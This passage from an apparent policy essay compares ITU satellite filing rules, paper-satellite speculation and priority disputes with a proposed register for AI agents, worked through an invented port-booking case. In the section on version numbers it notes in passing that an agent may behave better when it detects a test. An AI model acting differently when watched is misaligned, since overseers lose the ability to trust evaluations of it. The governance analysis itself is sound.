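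A 14-month delay uses up a sixth of the seven-year limit. One Board member warned that such long delays could lead governments and operators to disregard the rules.

Even four months would be far too slow for AI agents, since developers may replace a model in less time. An agent register would have to check routine notices automatically, within seconds, and leave only the difficult cases to people. Automatic checks seem feasible for comparing request limits with a host's capacity, but they would not help much with judging whether an agent's permissions are sensible.

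### Satellites outside their declared orbits

The Bureau examines a filing by comparing its declared values with the treaty and with other filings, but the satellites may later depart from those values. Germany had notified the ITU of COURIER-3, a non-geostationary satellite system. It reported that it had suspended the system on 2 November 2024, when the satellites KEPLER-6 and KEPLER-7 left orbit. The Bureau found that the lowest point of their orbits had differed from the notified value by more than 100 km since 3 March. It proposed 3 March as the true date of suspension, and Germany agreed.

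The date mattered because an operator has three years to resume a suspended system. Moving it eight months earlier also moved the deadline from November 2027 to March 2027. The Bureau could have shortened the three years too, since Germany had reported the suspension more than six months after the corrected date. It decided not to because Germany had acted in good faith and no rule stated how far this kind of system could stray from its declared orbit.

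In a similar case, the Board had to choose a date that did not really fit the facts. China had declared an altitude of 975 km for its CENTISPACE-2 system, but the first satellite's propulsion failed and left it at about 700 km. Ten more satellites were launched in January 2025, and after months of testing they climbed by at most 2 km a day. They came close enough to the declared altitude on 7 January 2026, almost four months after the deadline. The Bureau suggested using the launch date as the start of operation. Board members objected that this would set a bad precedent, and the Board chose the day of the deadline, 11 September 2025. The register therefore gives that day as the start of operation, although in the Bureau's view the satellites were still far from the declared altitude.

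Governments had already agreed on tolerances for many other systems in the ITU's *Resolution 8 (WRC-23)* (2023), which has applied provisionally since January 2025. It covers many non-geostationary systems for communications and broadcasting. For orbits up to 2,000 km high, an administration's duties depend on the size of the difference when it reports its satellites:

| Difference from the notified orbit | What the administration must do |
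|---|---|
| Up to 70 km in height and 2° in tilt | Explain the difference |
| 70–100 km, or 2–3° | Explain it and show that the satellites need no more protection than they would in the declared orbit |
| More than 100 km, or more than 3° | Correct the filing, or the satellites do not count as being in use |

After that, a satellite may not stay more than 30 km or 2° from a declared orbit for over 60 days in a row. If it does, the administration has 30 days to report the new position and 90 to correct the filing. Before the 60 days are up, the administration can instead tell the Bureau that it is suspending its use of the frequencies. An administration that does not report gets two reminders. If it ignores both, the Board can remove the satellites' protection from interference.

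Even a tolerance in kilometres needed a further rule. Resolution 8 measures orbits from the centre of the Earth, but the ITU minutes record that operators were using values for the Earth's radius that differed by up to 20 km, two-thirds of the 30 km tolerance. The Bureau had to publish a range of permitted values. COURIER-3 and CENTISPACE-2 fall outside the resolution, and in July 2026 the Board asked the Bureau to report on such systems to the 2027 conference.

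### A notice for the German freight firm

No international register seems to accept notices for AI agents. The draft below adapts the satellite procedure to the Brazilian port. The firm's name and the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sponsoring state | Germany |
| Deployer | Nordkai Fracht GmbH, Hamburg |
| Purpose | Booking truck slots for the firm's own containers |
| Model and version | Name of the American model, exact version, date of last change |
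| Permissions | Search for, book and cancel slots; spend up to €5,000 a day; may not open accounts or start other agents |
| Host systems | The terminal's booking interface only |
| Request limit | 30 a second for all copies together, including repeated requests |
| Identification | A public key, with which the terminal can check the agent's digital signature |
| Contact | A desk staffed day and night that can stop every copy within five minutes |
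| Validity | 1 December to 31 January |

The request limit is the most useful entry. If the Singaporean and Kenyan firms declare the same limit, the average delay should stay within a tenth of a second. If a fourth firm then declares 5 requests a second, the average delay at full load doubles to a fifth of a second. The register's operator could calculate this as soon as the fourth notice arrived and tell the four firms to negotiate, much as the Bureau does for satellite networks. The terminal's operator would also have to declare the terminal's capacity, and may not want to.

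Counting repeated requests towards the limit also prevents the pile-up that the terminal would otherwise suffer before a holiday.

Many deployers could not fill in the line for host systems in advance. An agent that controls a web browser, for example, may choose which sites to visit as it works. Its notice could instead name a type of site, such as freight marketplaces in South America, and set a low request limit for each site. Similarly, radio law often lets an administration notify the characteristics of a typical station and the area where such stations will operate, without listing each station.

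### Identifiers, agent cards and registries

Researchers have proposed several parts of such a notice. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, discussed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and another group suggested giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The ID would come with information for anyone dealing with that instance, which could include whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They thought IDs were most justified for systems that can have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, added ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company, report incidents and reverse what an agent has done.

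These IDs mainly help someone who has already encountered an agent. An ITU-style notice gives others a chance to object before the agent starts operating. It also names a government that has agreed to take responsibility for the agent.

Agent cards are already in use as part of Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. A card is a short file that lists an agent's name, provider, version, skills, web address and login method. Other agents read it to find out what the agent offers. In the port case, the terminal might publish a card for its booking agent, but the German agent could use the service without having a card of its own. The standard card also has no entry for a sponsoring state or for the number of requests an agent will send to others.

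Most existing registries help people find or keep track of agents and their tools. The official registry for the Model Context Protocol, which opened as a preview in September 2025, helps developers find tools for agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets a company keep track of agents within its own organisation. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to prior notification, because it provides for companies to register many high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them. But it defines high risk by uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a freight-booking agent would normally not be covered.

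Work on technical standards could supply the identification line. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Web Bot Auth, in which a bot signs its requests with a secret key and the website checks the signature against a public key from the bot's operator. A signature can prove which operator sent a request, but not that the operator's description of the agent is true. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on agent standards, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how to identify agents and control what they may do.

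### Too many agents, running too briefly

A company may start thousands of agents and shut them all down within hours. Notifying the register of each one would be pointless, because it would always be out of date. The satellite backlog developed under a manual system that handled far smaller numbers.

Administrations do not notify individual phones to the ITU, but they may have to notify the fixed stations that phones connect to. An agent register could likewise exempt personal assistants and require a notice from the company that provides them. The company's role matters when a hundred thousand assistants try to buy tickets for the same concert at ten o'clock, because each assistant sends only a few requests and only the provider can spread the requests over time.

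For businesses, one notice could cover a class of deployment, meaning all agents with the same deployer, purpose, permissions and model version. The request limit would have to apply to the whole class. Otherwise the German firm could declare 30 requests a second for a typical agent and then run 50 of them. Under the radio rules for typical stations, an earth station that can cause more interference than the typical one needs its own notice. An agent with unusually broad permissions or access to a hospital's systems might need one too.

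Short projects could follow the rules Loo describes for small satellite missions, which apply to systems of up to ten satellites in bands that need no coordination. The administration sends the notification within two months after launch, and the Bureau cancels the recording after at most three years, with no extension. Short-lived agents might have to be declared within an hour after starting, and their declarations might lapse after 30 days. Automatic expiry would also keep outdated entries out of the register. The recorded validity of one Saudi satellite network, KSU_CUBESAT, ended in March 2025, but the Board ordered its cancellation only a year later, after Saudi Arabia had failed to answer a request for evidence and two reminders.

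A deployer could abuse the short form by starting a new "temporary" class every month. The register should therefore count all of a deployer's classes on each host system together. That requires a reliable link between each notice and a real company, which is harder to establish than a request limit.

### What a version number reveals

Two agents running the same version of a model can behave very differently if their instructions or tools differ. The same agent may also act differently on two occasions, or behave better when it detects a test. A satellite's declared altitude is much more informative than an agent's declared model version, and outsiders can check it by tracking the satellite. The Brazilian terminal has no comparable way to check which model generates the German firm's requests.

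The model version is still worth declaring. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks, newer models reached truces far more often than older ones, so knowing an agent's version gives others some idea of how it is likely to behave. It also shows which agents might react to an event in the same way at the same time. If a developer finds a fault in one version, the register would show which deployers to warn.

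But most of the protection would have to come from limits that do not depend on the model's good behaviour. The terminal can refuse requests beyond thirty a second. The firm's bank can refuse payments above the daily maximum. Whoever sets up the agent can leave out the tool for opening accounts, although an agent with a web browser might still open them through the browser. A promise in the notice that the agent would "behave cooperatively" would offer almost no protection by comparison.

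Resolution 8 suggests how to handle changes. Slightly exceeding the request limit for a few seconds might require only an explanation. A new model version could require a statement that the declared limits still hold, plus a short test. New permissions or a higher limit would need a new notice, because other users might want to object. These thresholds are a matter of judgement. Hosts would also need to measure requests in the same way, because a limit of 30 a second allows 1,800 requests in one burst if the host averages over a minute, but not if it counts each second separately.

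### Trade secrets and security

The German firm's notice would show its competitors where the firm ships, when it expects to be busy and how much it may spend. It would also help attackers look for ways to misuse the agent's permissions. A rival could pretend to be the terminal and ask the firm's contact, who can stop the agent within five minutes, to do so.

Satellite operators accept that the ITU publishes technical data from their filings, and their satellites are hard to hide anyway. Much of what an agent does is visible only to its deployer and the host, so an agent register should probably keep most of each notice confidential. The terminal would see the request limit, public key and contact. Germany would hold the firm's identity, the permissions and the model version, and would release them to another government only if a complaint made them relevant. The EU's AI Act offers a precedent,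 since it puts certain police and migration systems in a non-public section of its database.

The other firms at the port need only the total declared load to estimate their delay. But with just three firms, each can learn a lot about its competitors from that total. The Kenyan firm can subtract its own 30 requests to find that its two competitors have declared 60 between them.

Secrecy also slows investigations. Domain-name registers used to publish the names and contact details of many website owners. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, registrars hid much of this information, and security researchers complained that fraud had become harder to trace. An agent register could reduce the problem by letting the terminal send an authenticated stop request to the German firm's desk without learning who the firm is. Kenya would still have to ask Germany for more information,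 and Germany might respond slowly.

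## Deciding who has to give way

A register could show that the agents at the Brazilian terminal will together send more requests than it can answer, but someone would still have to decide which firm cuts back. Radio law has several rules about who gives way, and they can favour different sides in the same conflict.

### Rank, safety and use without a claim

The treaty ranks radio services in each band as primary or secondary. A secondary station must not cause harmful interference to a primary one and cannot claim protection from it, even if the primary station gets its frequency later, as the ITU explains. Secondary stations can claim protection from other secondary stations that get their frequencies later.

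Radio amateurs were using the band between 1240 and 1300 MHz long before Europe's Galileo navigation satellites, but this did not protect them, and they have only secondary status there. Few of them transmit in the band, and mostly not for long, but the ITU (2023) noted that some had caused harmful interference to satellite-navigation receivers. After Galileo began using the band, CEPT, the association of European regulators, had to study how the two could share it. The 2023 conference then added a footnote to the treaty, reprinted in This Week in Amateur Radio. The amateurs kept their access, but governments that allow them in the band must now ensure that they do not cause harmful interference to satellite-navigation receivers.

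Safety services have a stronger claim. Governments have undertaken to act immediately when they learn of harmful interference to a distress or safety frequency. Satellite navigation, which aircraft depend on, is a current example. The ITU (2025) lists a statement of 17 March 2025 on protecting it, and the Bureau is helping governments resolve cases they have reported to the Board.

Under No. 4.4 of the Radio Regulations, a government can authorise a use that breaks the treaty's rules, provided the station causes no harmful interference to stations that follow the rules and claims no protection from them. This is weaker than secondary status, because the station has no claim to protection even from a secondary station that arrives later. Several satellite networks send signals between satellites on these terms at frequencies between 1 and 3 GHz. According to the ITU (2025), the allocation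 for mobile satellite services in that range does not cover such links.

No. 4.4 suits experiments but is an uncomfortable basis for a large business. GSOA (2025), a satellite industry body, warned that without clear rules for connecting satellites directly to ordinary phones, more governments might authorise the service under No. 4.4. De Looper (2026) reported in *Regulators look to WRC-27 for direct-to-device rules* that regulators from Spain, the UK and the US want the 2027 conference to set a permanent framework.

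Governments have also divided some bands in advance, so that each country holds a share whether or not it is ready to use it. A 1977 plan for television satellites gave countries outside the Americas their own channels, including five for the UK at 31° West. The plan kept those channels available until a British company began broadcasting on them in 1990, but it also left them unused for thirteen years.

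### First come, first served

In most satellite bands, a newcomer has to seek agreement from those who filed earlier. Lawyers disagree about how much the earlier filer owes in return. Jakhu, in *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements*, holds that a state that registered first has no legal obligation to accommodate a latecomer. Roberts, in *A Lost Connection*, thinks some obligation remains, though early registration strengthens the first state's negotiating position. The ITU itself said that filing first gives no "particular priority" and only identifies whom a newcomer must coordinate with, according to International Business Times' *Startup Beats Elon Musk's SpaceX, Jeff Bezos' Blue Origins In Space Internet*.

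In practice, an early filing can matter a great deal. Eutelsat, a French satellite operator, was using frequencies at 28.5° East when its rival SES claimed them from October 2013. SES had a contract with a German company whose licence was based on German filings, and TV Technology's *SES-Eutelsat orbital slot battle escalates* quotes SES's statement that those filings had priority under ITU rules. Eutelsat objected that SES had promised in 1999 to respect its operations there. After an arbitration ruling and an injunction from a court in Bonn, Eutelsat stopped using the frequencies and SES took over during the night of 3–4 October (Eutelsat, 2013).

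Filing order can also give one system sole use of a band. For decades, satellites in other orbits had to give way to geostationary ones in most commercial bands, whichever came first. *Constellations of satellites* (Rancy, 2020), by a former director of the Bureau, calls this rule a death warrant for most commercial non-geostationary networks. The 1995 conference dropped it in 1 GHz of spectrum and switched to filing order there. The main beneficiary was Teledesic, a planned internet network of 840 satellites backed by Bill Gates, which filed right after the conference. Studies then found that Teledesic could not share the frequencies with any other system, so only the first system to file could use them. Teledesic's rights expired after the dot-com crash, and geostationary satellites occupied the band.

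The 1997 conference tried another approach in 7 GHz of spectrum. It set fixed limits on the interference that a non-geostationary system may cause to geostationary ones, and a system that exceeds them loses its right to use the band. An operator therefore knows before launch what it must do to protect the older satellites. But governments last revised the main limits in 2000, and Kane and Scherer (2026), in *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, argue that they now restrict newer systems more than is needed to protect geostationary satellites. A report from ICLE, an American law and economics centre, and the think tank New America estimates that updating the limits could raise satellite data capacity by up to 700%. Both publications advocate American positions at the 2027 conference. Still, a limit on agents' requests would need revising much more often than once in 25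 years.

### Certainty for investors or a share for everyone

Supporters of first come, first served mainly argue that it protects investment. A satellite is expensive, works for about 15 years on average, and is hard to change once in orbit. Its developer has to choose frequencies long before earning anything from them. Roberts explains that a public register with protection for early entrants lets developers plan around existing systems and lowers their risk. Existing users also get some protection without anyone having to enforce it. The rule is also easy to administer, because the Bureau can compare dates without judging whether a Kenyan television service deserves a frequency more than a German one.

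Critics reply that the countries that could afford satellites early were bound to get the best places. Article 44 of the ITU constitution calls radio frequencies and orbits "limited natural resources". It requires governments to use them efficiently so that countries can have "equitable access", with allowance for a country's geography and the particular needs of developing countries. Galeriu (2018), in *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space*, asks how first come, first served can be equitable when the resource is this scarce. At the two-degree spacing Galeriu gives, the geostationary orbit has room for 180 satellites, too few for every ITU member state to have one. That somewhat exaggerates the shortage, because satellites that serve different regions or use different frequencies can sit closer together. But only a small part of the orbit is useful for a link such as the one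 between Europe and North America.

Eight equatorial countries, including Brazil and Kenya, went much further in the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), usually called the Bogota Declaration. They claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, so it is a natural resource of the countries below and not part of outer space. Anyone who wanted to keep a satellite there would need their permission. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate outer space, but they pointed out that it does not define where space begins. They called what the rich countries were doing a "technological partition of the orbit, which is simply a national appropriation".

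The legal claim failed. Earth's gravity holds every satellite and the Moon in orbit, so it is hard to see why it should create territory at only one altitude. In 2000 the UN's space committee endorsed the view that the geostationary orbit is part of outer space. When Colombia raised the matter again at the 2015 radio conference, the ITU recorded that 17 countries, including Germany, the US and the UK, declared that they could not recognise such claims.

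The equatorial countries' complaint was stronger than their claim to own the orbit. ITU resolutions reject permanent occupation of orbital positions, but Roberts describes how operators come close to it by declaring very long lifetimes, replacing old satellites and applying again for later periods. Galeriu adds that no ITU provision obliges a state to return a position when its satellite stops working. Some scholars doubt that the equatorial countries expected to own the orbit, and think they wanted to put pressure on those filling it up.

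Colombia later argued for access without claiming ownership. Oberst (2002) reported in *Equitable Access To Space* that Colombia submitted proposals that year on how countries get access to the orbit, after the ITU had failed to keep up with a surge in filings. The dispute continues in newer bands. According to the US government page *World Radiocommunication Conference*, the 2027 conference's agenda includes equitable access for satellite services to several bands between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz.

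### Four ways to divide the terminal

The choice of rule would matter just as much to the freight firms. Suppose the Brazilian terminal can take 90 requests a second before delays grow too long, and each of the three firms wants to send 50 a second in the week before the holiday. The German firm declared its agent first, then the Singaporean firm, then the Kenyan one. The Kenyan firm is collecting refrigerated medicines, and the others ordinary goods. One more request a second is worth €60 a day to the Singaporean firm, €40 to the German and €20 to the Kenyan. These figures are invented, and the comparison is an inference from the radio rules.

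| Priority by | German firm | Singaporean firm | Kenyan firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of declaration | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Function (medicines first, then time) | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Equal share | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Payment | 40 | 50 | 0 |

*Requests a second that each firm may send*

Each firm does best under a different rule, so the firms are unlikely to agree once they know their positions. Governments would have to choose the rule before they know whose firms will arrive first or have the most money.

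Under priority by time, the Kenyan firm gets nothing because it declared last. It could still operate on terms like those of No. 4.4, sending requests only while the others leave room and stopping when delays grow. That would work at three in the morning, but not in the week before the holiday, when the firm most needs slots and the others would leave no room.

Priority by function helps the Kenyan firm but depends on firms labelling their cargo honestly. A request to book a truck for vaccines looks exactly like one for shoes, whereas a navigation signal is recognisably different from an amateur's voice. Every firm would therefore have a reason to claim that its containers held medicines. The terminal could demand customs documents before granting priority and bar firms that lie, but it would need help from governments to check. A short list of priority functions would be easier to police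 than a full ranking of cargo. Hardly anyone would dispute, for example, that all three firms should wait if the fire brigade's agent needs the terminal's gates opened.

Dividing capacity equally requires a rule for who gets a share. In the planned radio bands, each country gets one. If the terminal reserved a share for each of the ITU's more than 190 member states, each could send about one request every two seconds, and most of that capacity would go unused. Dividing it among only the firms present would avoid the waste, but a fourth firm would cut each share from 30 requests a second to 22.5. The German firm could also set up two subsidiaries and collect three shares.

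When firms pay for capacity, it goes to those that earn the most from it. At €40, the price at which demand matches supply, the terminal collects €3,600 a day and the Kenyan firm is left out. Suppose the terminal instead gives each firm 30 requests a second and lets them trade at that price. The Kenyan firm sells its share for €1,200, twice what the share is worth to it, and the other two end up with the same capacity as before. As Coase pointed out, the initial allocation determines who pays whom. But patients waiting for the medicines take no part in the bargain, and the price may reflect the firm's bank balance more than their need. Roberts recommends auctions for satellite positions, but at a port they would give the terminal's owner less reason to expand its interface, because the owner earns more when the interface is congested.

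The best default for busy periods is probably to give each firm an equal share of access that it can trade, with an exception for safety. A small firm can then use its share or sell it, and the terminal does not need to judge whose cargo matters. The terminal must, however, know which accounts belong to the same firm.

### What an early agent would be protecting

The German firm might object that it was there first. No published work seems to have tested whether being first should count for AI agents, so the arguments here are inferences too.

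The main reason to protect early satellites is that a latecomer could make an expensive machine nearly useless for the rest of its life. An agent is much easier to adjust. The German firm can change its agent's request rate in a settings file, and an agent that has to slow down at this terminal can still work at full speed at another. The firm may have spent months connecting the agent to its own systems, but a cut from 50 requests a second to 30 does not destroy that work.

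Filing dates are also a poor measure of investment, even for satellites. Teledesic had priority for a network that existed only as a plan. OneWeb, facing rivals with earlier filings, acquired rights to a French network from the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space. According to TMF Associates, that network's filing dated from April 2013, almost two years before the earliest date Telesat had cited for OneWeb's own. Agents cost far less to declare than satellites, so their filing dates would be an even worse measure of spending.

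The German firm does have a stronger claim to the slots it has already booked. Once a slot is confirmed, the firm hires a driver and promises a customer a delivery date, so it loses money if someone takes the slot away. First come, first served therefore makes much more sense for confirmed bookings than for the right to keep sending requests, which the firm could share without breaking any promise. An agent doing long physical work, such as controlling irrigation from a shared canal, might deserve protection for a whole season, because a farmer cannot replant halfway through.

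If an agent has a priority date, regulators must decide whether updates change it. Satellite operators have the same problem, and an ITU workshop discussed how changes to a constellation may affect its "sacrosanct" priority date. If every new model version gave an agent a new date, a firm would lose its place by fixing a fault. But if updates never changed the date, a firm could declare an agent with a small load early and later increase that load tenfold. A reasonable compromise would keep the old date for the load in the original notice and give any increase a new one.

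### Proving who came first

It can be hard to settle who arrived first, even among satellite operators. IEEE Spectrum's *SpaceX, OneWeb, or Kepler Communications* covers a dispute over which operator launched first in one band. If operators in that band cannot agree on how to share it, American rules let only the first two choose a portion of spectrum at either end. An analyst told the magazine that the third operator could be "hopping all over the place".

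For AI agents, a register could record the order of declarations fairly easily by stamping each notice with the time on the register's clock. The order of individual requests is harder to establish. A sender can forge the time on its message, so only the host's records are useful, and the host may favour its best customers. A large host also receives requests through several computers. If two of their clocks differ by five milliseconds, the records can put two requests that arrive two milliseconds apart in the wrong order.

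Even with accurate clocks, the result would be unfair because requests from nearby agents arrive sooner. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. Suppose the terminal is at Santos, Brazil, and a slot there is cancelled. A request needs at least 50 milliseconds to arrive from Hamburg and about 80 from Singapore, so if both agents react at the same moment, the German one wins by 30 milliseconds. The Singaporean firm can remove this disadvantage by running its agent on a server near the port, but the German firm then has to do the same. Both pay for faster access, the port gains no slots, and a firm that cannot afford a local server falls further behind.

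Declarations would have the same problem if filing were automatic and almost free. When the register opened for the holiday season, thousands of notices could arrive in the first second, some from firms with no plans to use the terminal, and priority would go to whoever had the fastest software.

The FCC, the American satellite regulator, has a partial remedy. After OneWeb applied for access to the American market, the FCC set a cut-off date for rival applications (FCC, 2017). Applicants in the same round compete under common rules. The twelve days between Telesat's and OneWeb's ITU filings in January 2015 do not decide who gets into such a round, though they still matter internationally.

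The terminal could use a much shorter round, collecting all requests for a cancelled slot over one second and then drawing lots. This would make the 30-millisecond advantage worthless. The wait wouldn't matter to anyone booking a truck for the next morning, although it could be too long for agents that balance an electricity grid. Each firm would need to be limited to one entry in the draw, however many requests it sent. Otherwise the agents would flood the terminal again to improve their odds.

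## Claims that exist only on paper

Deployers will declare agents they never mean to run if declaring early gives them a better position and costs almost nothing. Satellite operators and governments have filed for satellites they never meant to launch since at least 1990. Regulators call this over-filing and the resulting entries paper satellites.

### Why a cheap claim attracts speculators

A satellite filing works like a cheap financial option. The filer gets seven years to find money and customers, and newcomers have to negotiate with the filer in the meantime. If the project fails, the filer loses little more than the fee. It can therefore make sense to file for a system that has a 1% chance of being launched.

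*Paralysis by Phantom* (Lyall, 1996) describes the damage done by filings for satellite systems that existed only on paper. Operators with real satellites had to coordinate with these systems, and others could be put off altogether because they couldn't tell whether an earlier filing was genuine. The Bureau spent time examining these filings. Sometimes a filer won a real concession from the other side by "modifying" a design it had barely begun to plan, so it could benefit without launching anything.

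Many unbuilt systems began as honest plans. Falle, Wright and colleagues list funding problems, lost political support and engineering trouble among the usual reasons for failure in *One million (paper) satellites*. An honest plan that will fail looks much like a speculative one when it is filed.

### Tonga's sixteen positions

In March 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with no satellites, claimed sixteen positions in geostationary orbit, almost 9% of the world's total at two-degree spacing. *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (van Fossen 1999) gives the fullest account. The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American former chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, who had noticed that Intelsat was not claiming positions over the fast-growing Asia-Pacific region. Filing was free, and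 Tonga did not have to show that it could pay for a satellite. Tongasat, a company in which the king's daughter soon held 60%, planned to lease the positions for about $2 million a year each, or $32 million for all sixteen.

Galeriu recounts that Intelsat called this financial speculation and Colombia called it a breach of equitable access. In 1991 Tonga agreed with the ITU to keep six positions and give up the rest. It soon added three more, which made it the sixth-largest holder in the world.

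Tonga had a case too, since American-owned satellites occupied almost half of all positions and a poor country could use a position only with foreign money. By May 1994, Tonga's lessees had also put three satellites, all Russian, in its positions. Capacity there cost as little as $700,000 a year per transponder (the unit that relays a signal), less than half the normal price. Van Fossen thinks these prices explain most of the hostility to Tongasat.

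The venture was fragile, though. Indonesia moved a satellite into one of Tonga's positions in 1992, and Tonga threatened to jam Indonesian links in response. The main lessee, Rimsat, went bankrupt in 1995, and its Russian suppliers took over its two remaining satellites. In 1998 Tongasat could not say how much money the Tongan government had received.

Tonga acted mostly as a broker, charging others for claims they needed. It never planned to operate the satellites itself, but several of its positions came into use. A test based only on whether the claimant would use the claim itself would therefore have been too harsh on Tonga.

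### Iran's two entries

Iran planned two communication satellites named Zohreh and registered positions for them at 34° and 26° East. As the seven-year deadline approached, the ITU had no proof that either had been launched. The Board was unwilling to contradict a government's statement that a satellite was operating. According to Galeriu, it instead argued that Iran had suspended operation at 34° for more than the two years then allowed. It announced the deletion of that entry in July 2011, and Iran finally lost the position in 2012 after failing to meet a condition for keeping it.

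Iran reported that it was using the frequencies at 26° East. The Board suspected that a series of other satellites had made it look that way. France was next in line and argued that Iran had lost its rights, but the Board let the entry stand and told Iran, France and Saudi Arabia to coordinate. After another two years, France used half the frequencies, and Iran and Saudi Arabia had to share the rest.

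A government can meet a use requirement by temporarily renting someone else's satellite. This might be a sensible way to start a service, or it might only preserve a claim, and the Board had little way to tell which.

### A million satellites, then 203,000 more

Later filings for constellations in low orbit have been much larger than Tonga's claim. Falle and colleagues counted more than 300 constellations of at least ten satellites in the ITU's database for 2017 to 2022. These constellations together came to over a million satellites, more than 115 times the number then operating. Eight of them had more than 10,000 satellites each. The researchers tried to exclude repeated filings for the same satellites, but some may remain because companies do not always reveal which filings belong together.

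The largest was Cinnamon-937, a system of 337,320 satellites that Rwanda filed in September 2021. Media reports linked it to E-Space, a French company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. In June 2023 France filed a separate system of 116,640 satellites for E-Space, and the trade press reported that the company had scaled back the Rwandan system. Hill reports in *Weekly Wrap*, a column for the spectrum news service PolicyTracker, that none of the Rwandan satellites has reached orbit.

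In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites in roughly 14 constellations. Two of these, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 96,714 satellites each. Their operator is a research institute that China registered the same month, as the state broadcaster CGTN reported. Hill adds that China filed the two applications a day before it registered the institute. *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026), published in June by the trade site Advanced Television, gives a higher total.

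China's radio regulation centre said such filings are routine because the rules require them two to seven years before launch, a statement that Alta Grove repeated. Cheng and Ma (2026) point out in *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* that a filing does not settle whether the satellites will fly, since they must still pass technical review and meet deployment deadlines. In the legal commentary *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, Grey (2026) sees the filing as a strategic move by a state and argues that its scale alone rules out a near-term deployment plan.

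Both sides are partly right. China does have to file early, and its companies have serious plans for about 28,000 satellites in two constellations. But SpaceX, by far the busiest launcher, put up about 2,300 satellites in 2025. At that rate, launching all the satellites in the CTC-1 and CTC-2 filings would take about 84 years.

### Borrowed flags and split systems

A company can file through a country other than its own. Norway, Germany and the United States have all filed for SpaceX, while Papua New Guinea filed for the American company Omnispace and Solomon Islands for the Australian company Fleet Space. Tonga is also filing for companies again. In October 2023, Space Intel Report wrote that SpaceX was filing for a system of nearly 30,000 satellites through Tonga.

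Falle and colleagues compare this to flags of convenience, under which shipowners register vessels in countries with light rules and lax enforcement. Countries differ in what they charge for filings, how closely they check them and how much they reveal about the company behind them. The researchers do not accuse the small states of bad faith, since filing gives these states a way into a high-tech industry. But anyone with a complaint may then face a sponsoring state with few engineers and little control over the company.

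Companies also split one system across several filings. SpaceX's second-generation Starlink constellation was submitted as about 22 filings. The ITU checks each filing separately against the limits that protect geostationary satellites, and it has found that some operators split their systems because a single filing would exceed those limits. The ITU advises against splitting systems but, as of 2023, had not prohibited it. CTC-1 and CTC-2, which each have 3,660 orbital planes, may be another case. Ukraine's National Space Facilities Control and Test Center thinks they belong to a single initiative.

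The same trick would work at the Brazilian port. A firm that wants to send 90 requests a second could declare three agents at 30 requests a second each, using a different country for each one, and all three notices would pass.

### What governments have tried

The 1997 radio conference introduced the ITU's administrative due diligence rule, now in Resolution 49. It requires the administration to report the satellite's manufacturer, the number of satellites ordered, the launch company and the launch window. A speculator can't easily produce these details, because a real manufacturer has to vouch for them. But Vo (2022), in *Administrative due diligence*, explains that the information is due only 30 days after the seven-year period ends. If it doesn't arrive, the Bureau cancels the network, but by then the claim has obstructed other operators for seven years. Resolution 49 therefore clears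 away dead claims but does little to prevent them. Lyall had also objected, the year before the conference, that due diligence relies on governments to check their own applicants, and that governments that failed to do so had caused the trouble.

In 1998, governments agreed on the principle of charging fees for satellite filings, partly to deter applications for satellites nobody would build. According to Via Satellite (2003), the new fees probably increased the number of filings at first. Later they seem to have reduced speculation in the geostationary orbit somewhat. But governments rejected fees set explicitly to deter over-filing, so the ITU may charge only enough to cover its costs.

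For constellations, the fees were tiny per satellite. *Cost Recovery for Satellite Neworks Filings* (Falou Dine, 2024) sets out the old formula, which multiplied the number of frequency assignments by the number of station types and signal types. It left out the number of satellites, and a coordination request for one configuration cost at most 66,934 Swiss francs. For a system the size of CTC-1, that is about 70 centimes per satellite.

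On 1 January 2026, days after China's filings, the ITU removed the ceiling on its filing fees, began to count satellites when setting them and stopped giving large constellations free filings (ITU, 2025). A request for 96,714 satellites in similar orbits now costs a little over 200,000 francs, or about 2 francs per satellite, instead of the old maximum fee. China may have filed when it did to avoid the new fees, though the saving would be trivial beside the cost of a constellation. An expert group had suggested the January date because administrations and operators had already set their 2025 budgets, according to the ITU's *Final Report of the Council Expert Group on Council Decision 482* (2025).

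The seven-year limit is stricter. In March 2022 the Board refused Luxembourg more time for its Cleosat constellation. It also asked Papua New Guinea, which had filed for the satellite operator Intelsat, why nobody had ordered a satellite, but let the country apply again (Forrester, 2022, *ITU toughens up on late satellites*). In July 2026 the ITU refused Australia more time for the Optus 11 satellite, according to Space Intel Report. Firm deadlines hurt some genuine projects that run late, but if the Board granted extensions freely, speculators would ask for them too.

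In 2009 the ITU also asked governments to remove unused frequency assignments from its register, which other operators had to respect. Governments and the ITU then removed 145 satellite networks, 45% of those investigated. One reason so many unused entries had built up is that governments did not define until 2012 what counts as bringing a frequency into use.

### Milestones that can take fourteen years

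An operator used to be able to keep its claim to a constellation of thousands of satellites by launching just one. In 2019 governments added milestones in Resolution 35, which covers many of these constellations. After the seven-year period ends, an operator must have 10% of its satellites in orbit within two years, 50% within five and all of them within seven. An operator that misses a milestone keeps only part of its claim. The limit is ten times the number of satellites it has launched at the first milestone, twice the number launched at the second, and only the number launched at the third.

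Hill notes that an operator could launch its first satellite in year seven and finish in year fourteen. For CTC-1, filed at the end of 2025, the dates would be roughly as follows:

| Deadline | Satellites required |
|---|---|
| End of 2032 | 1 |
| End of 2034 | 9,672 |
| End of 2037 | 48,357 |
| End of 2039 | 96,714 |

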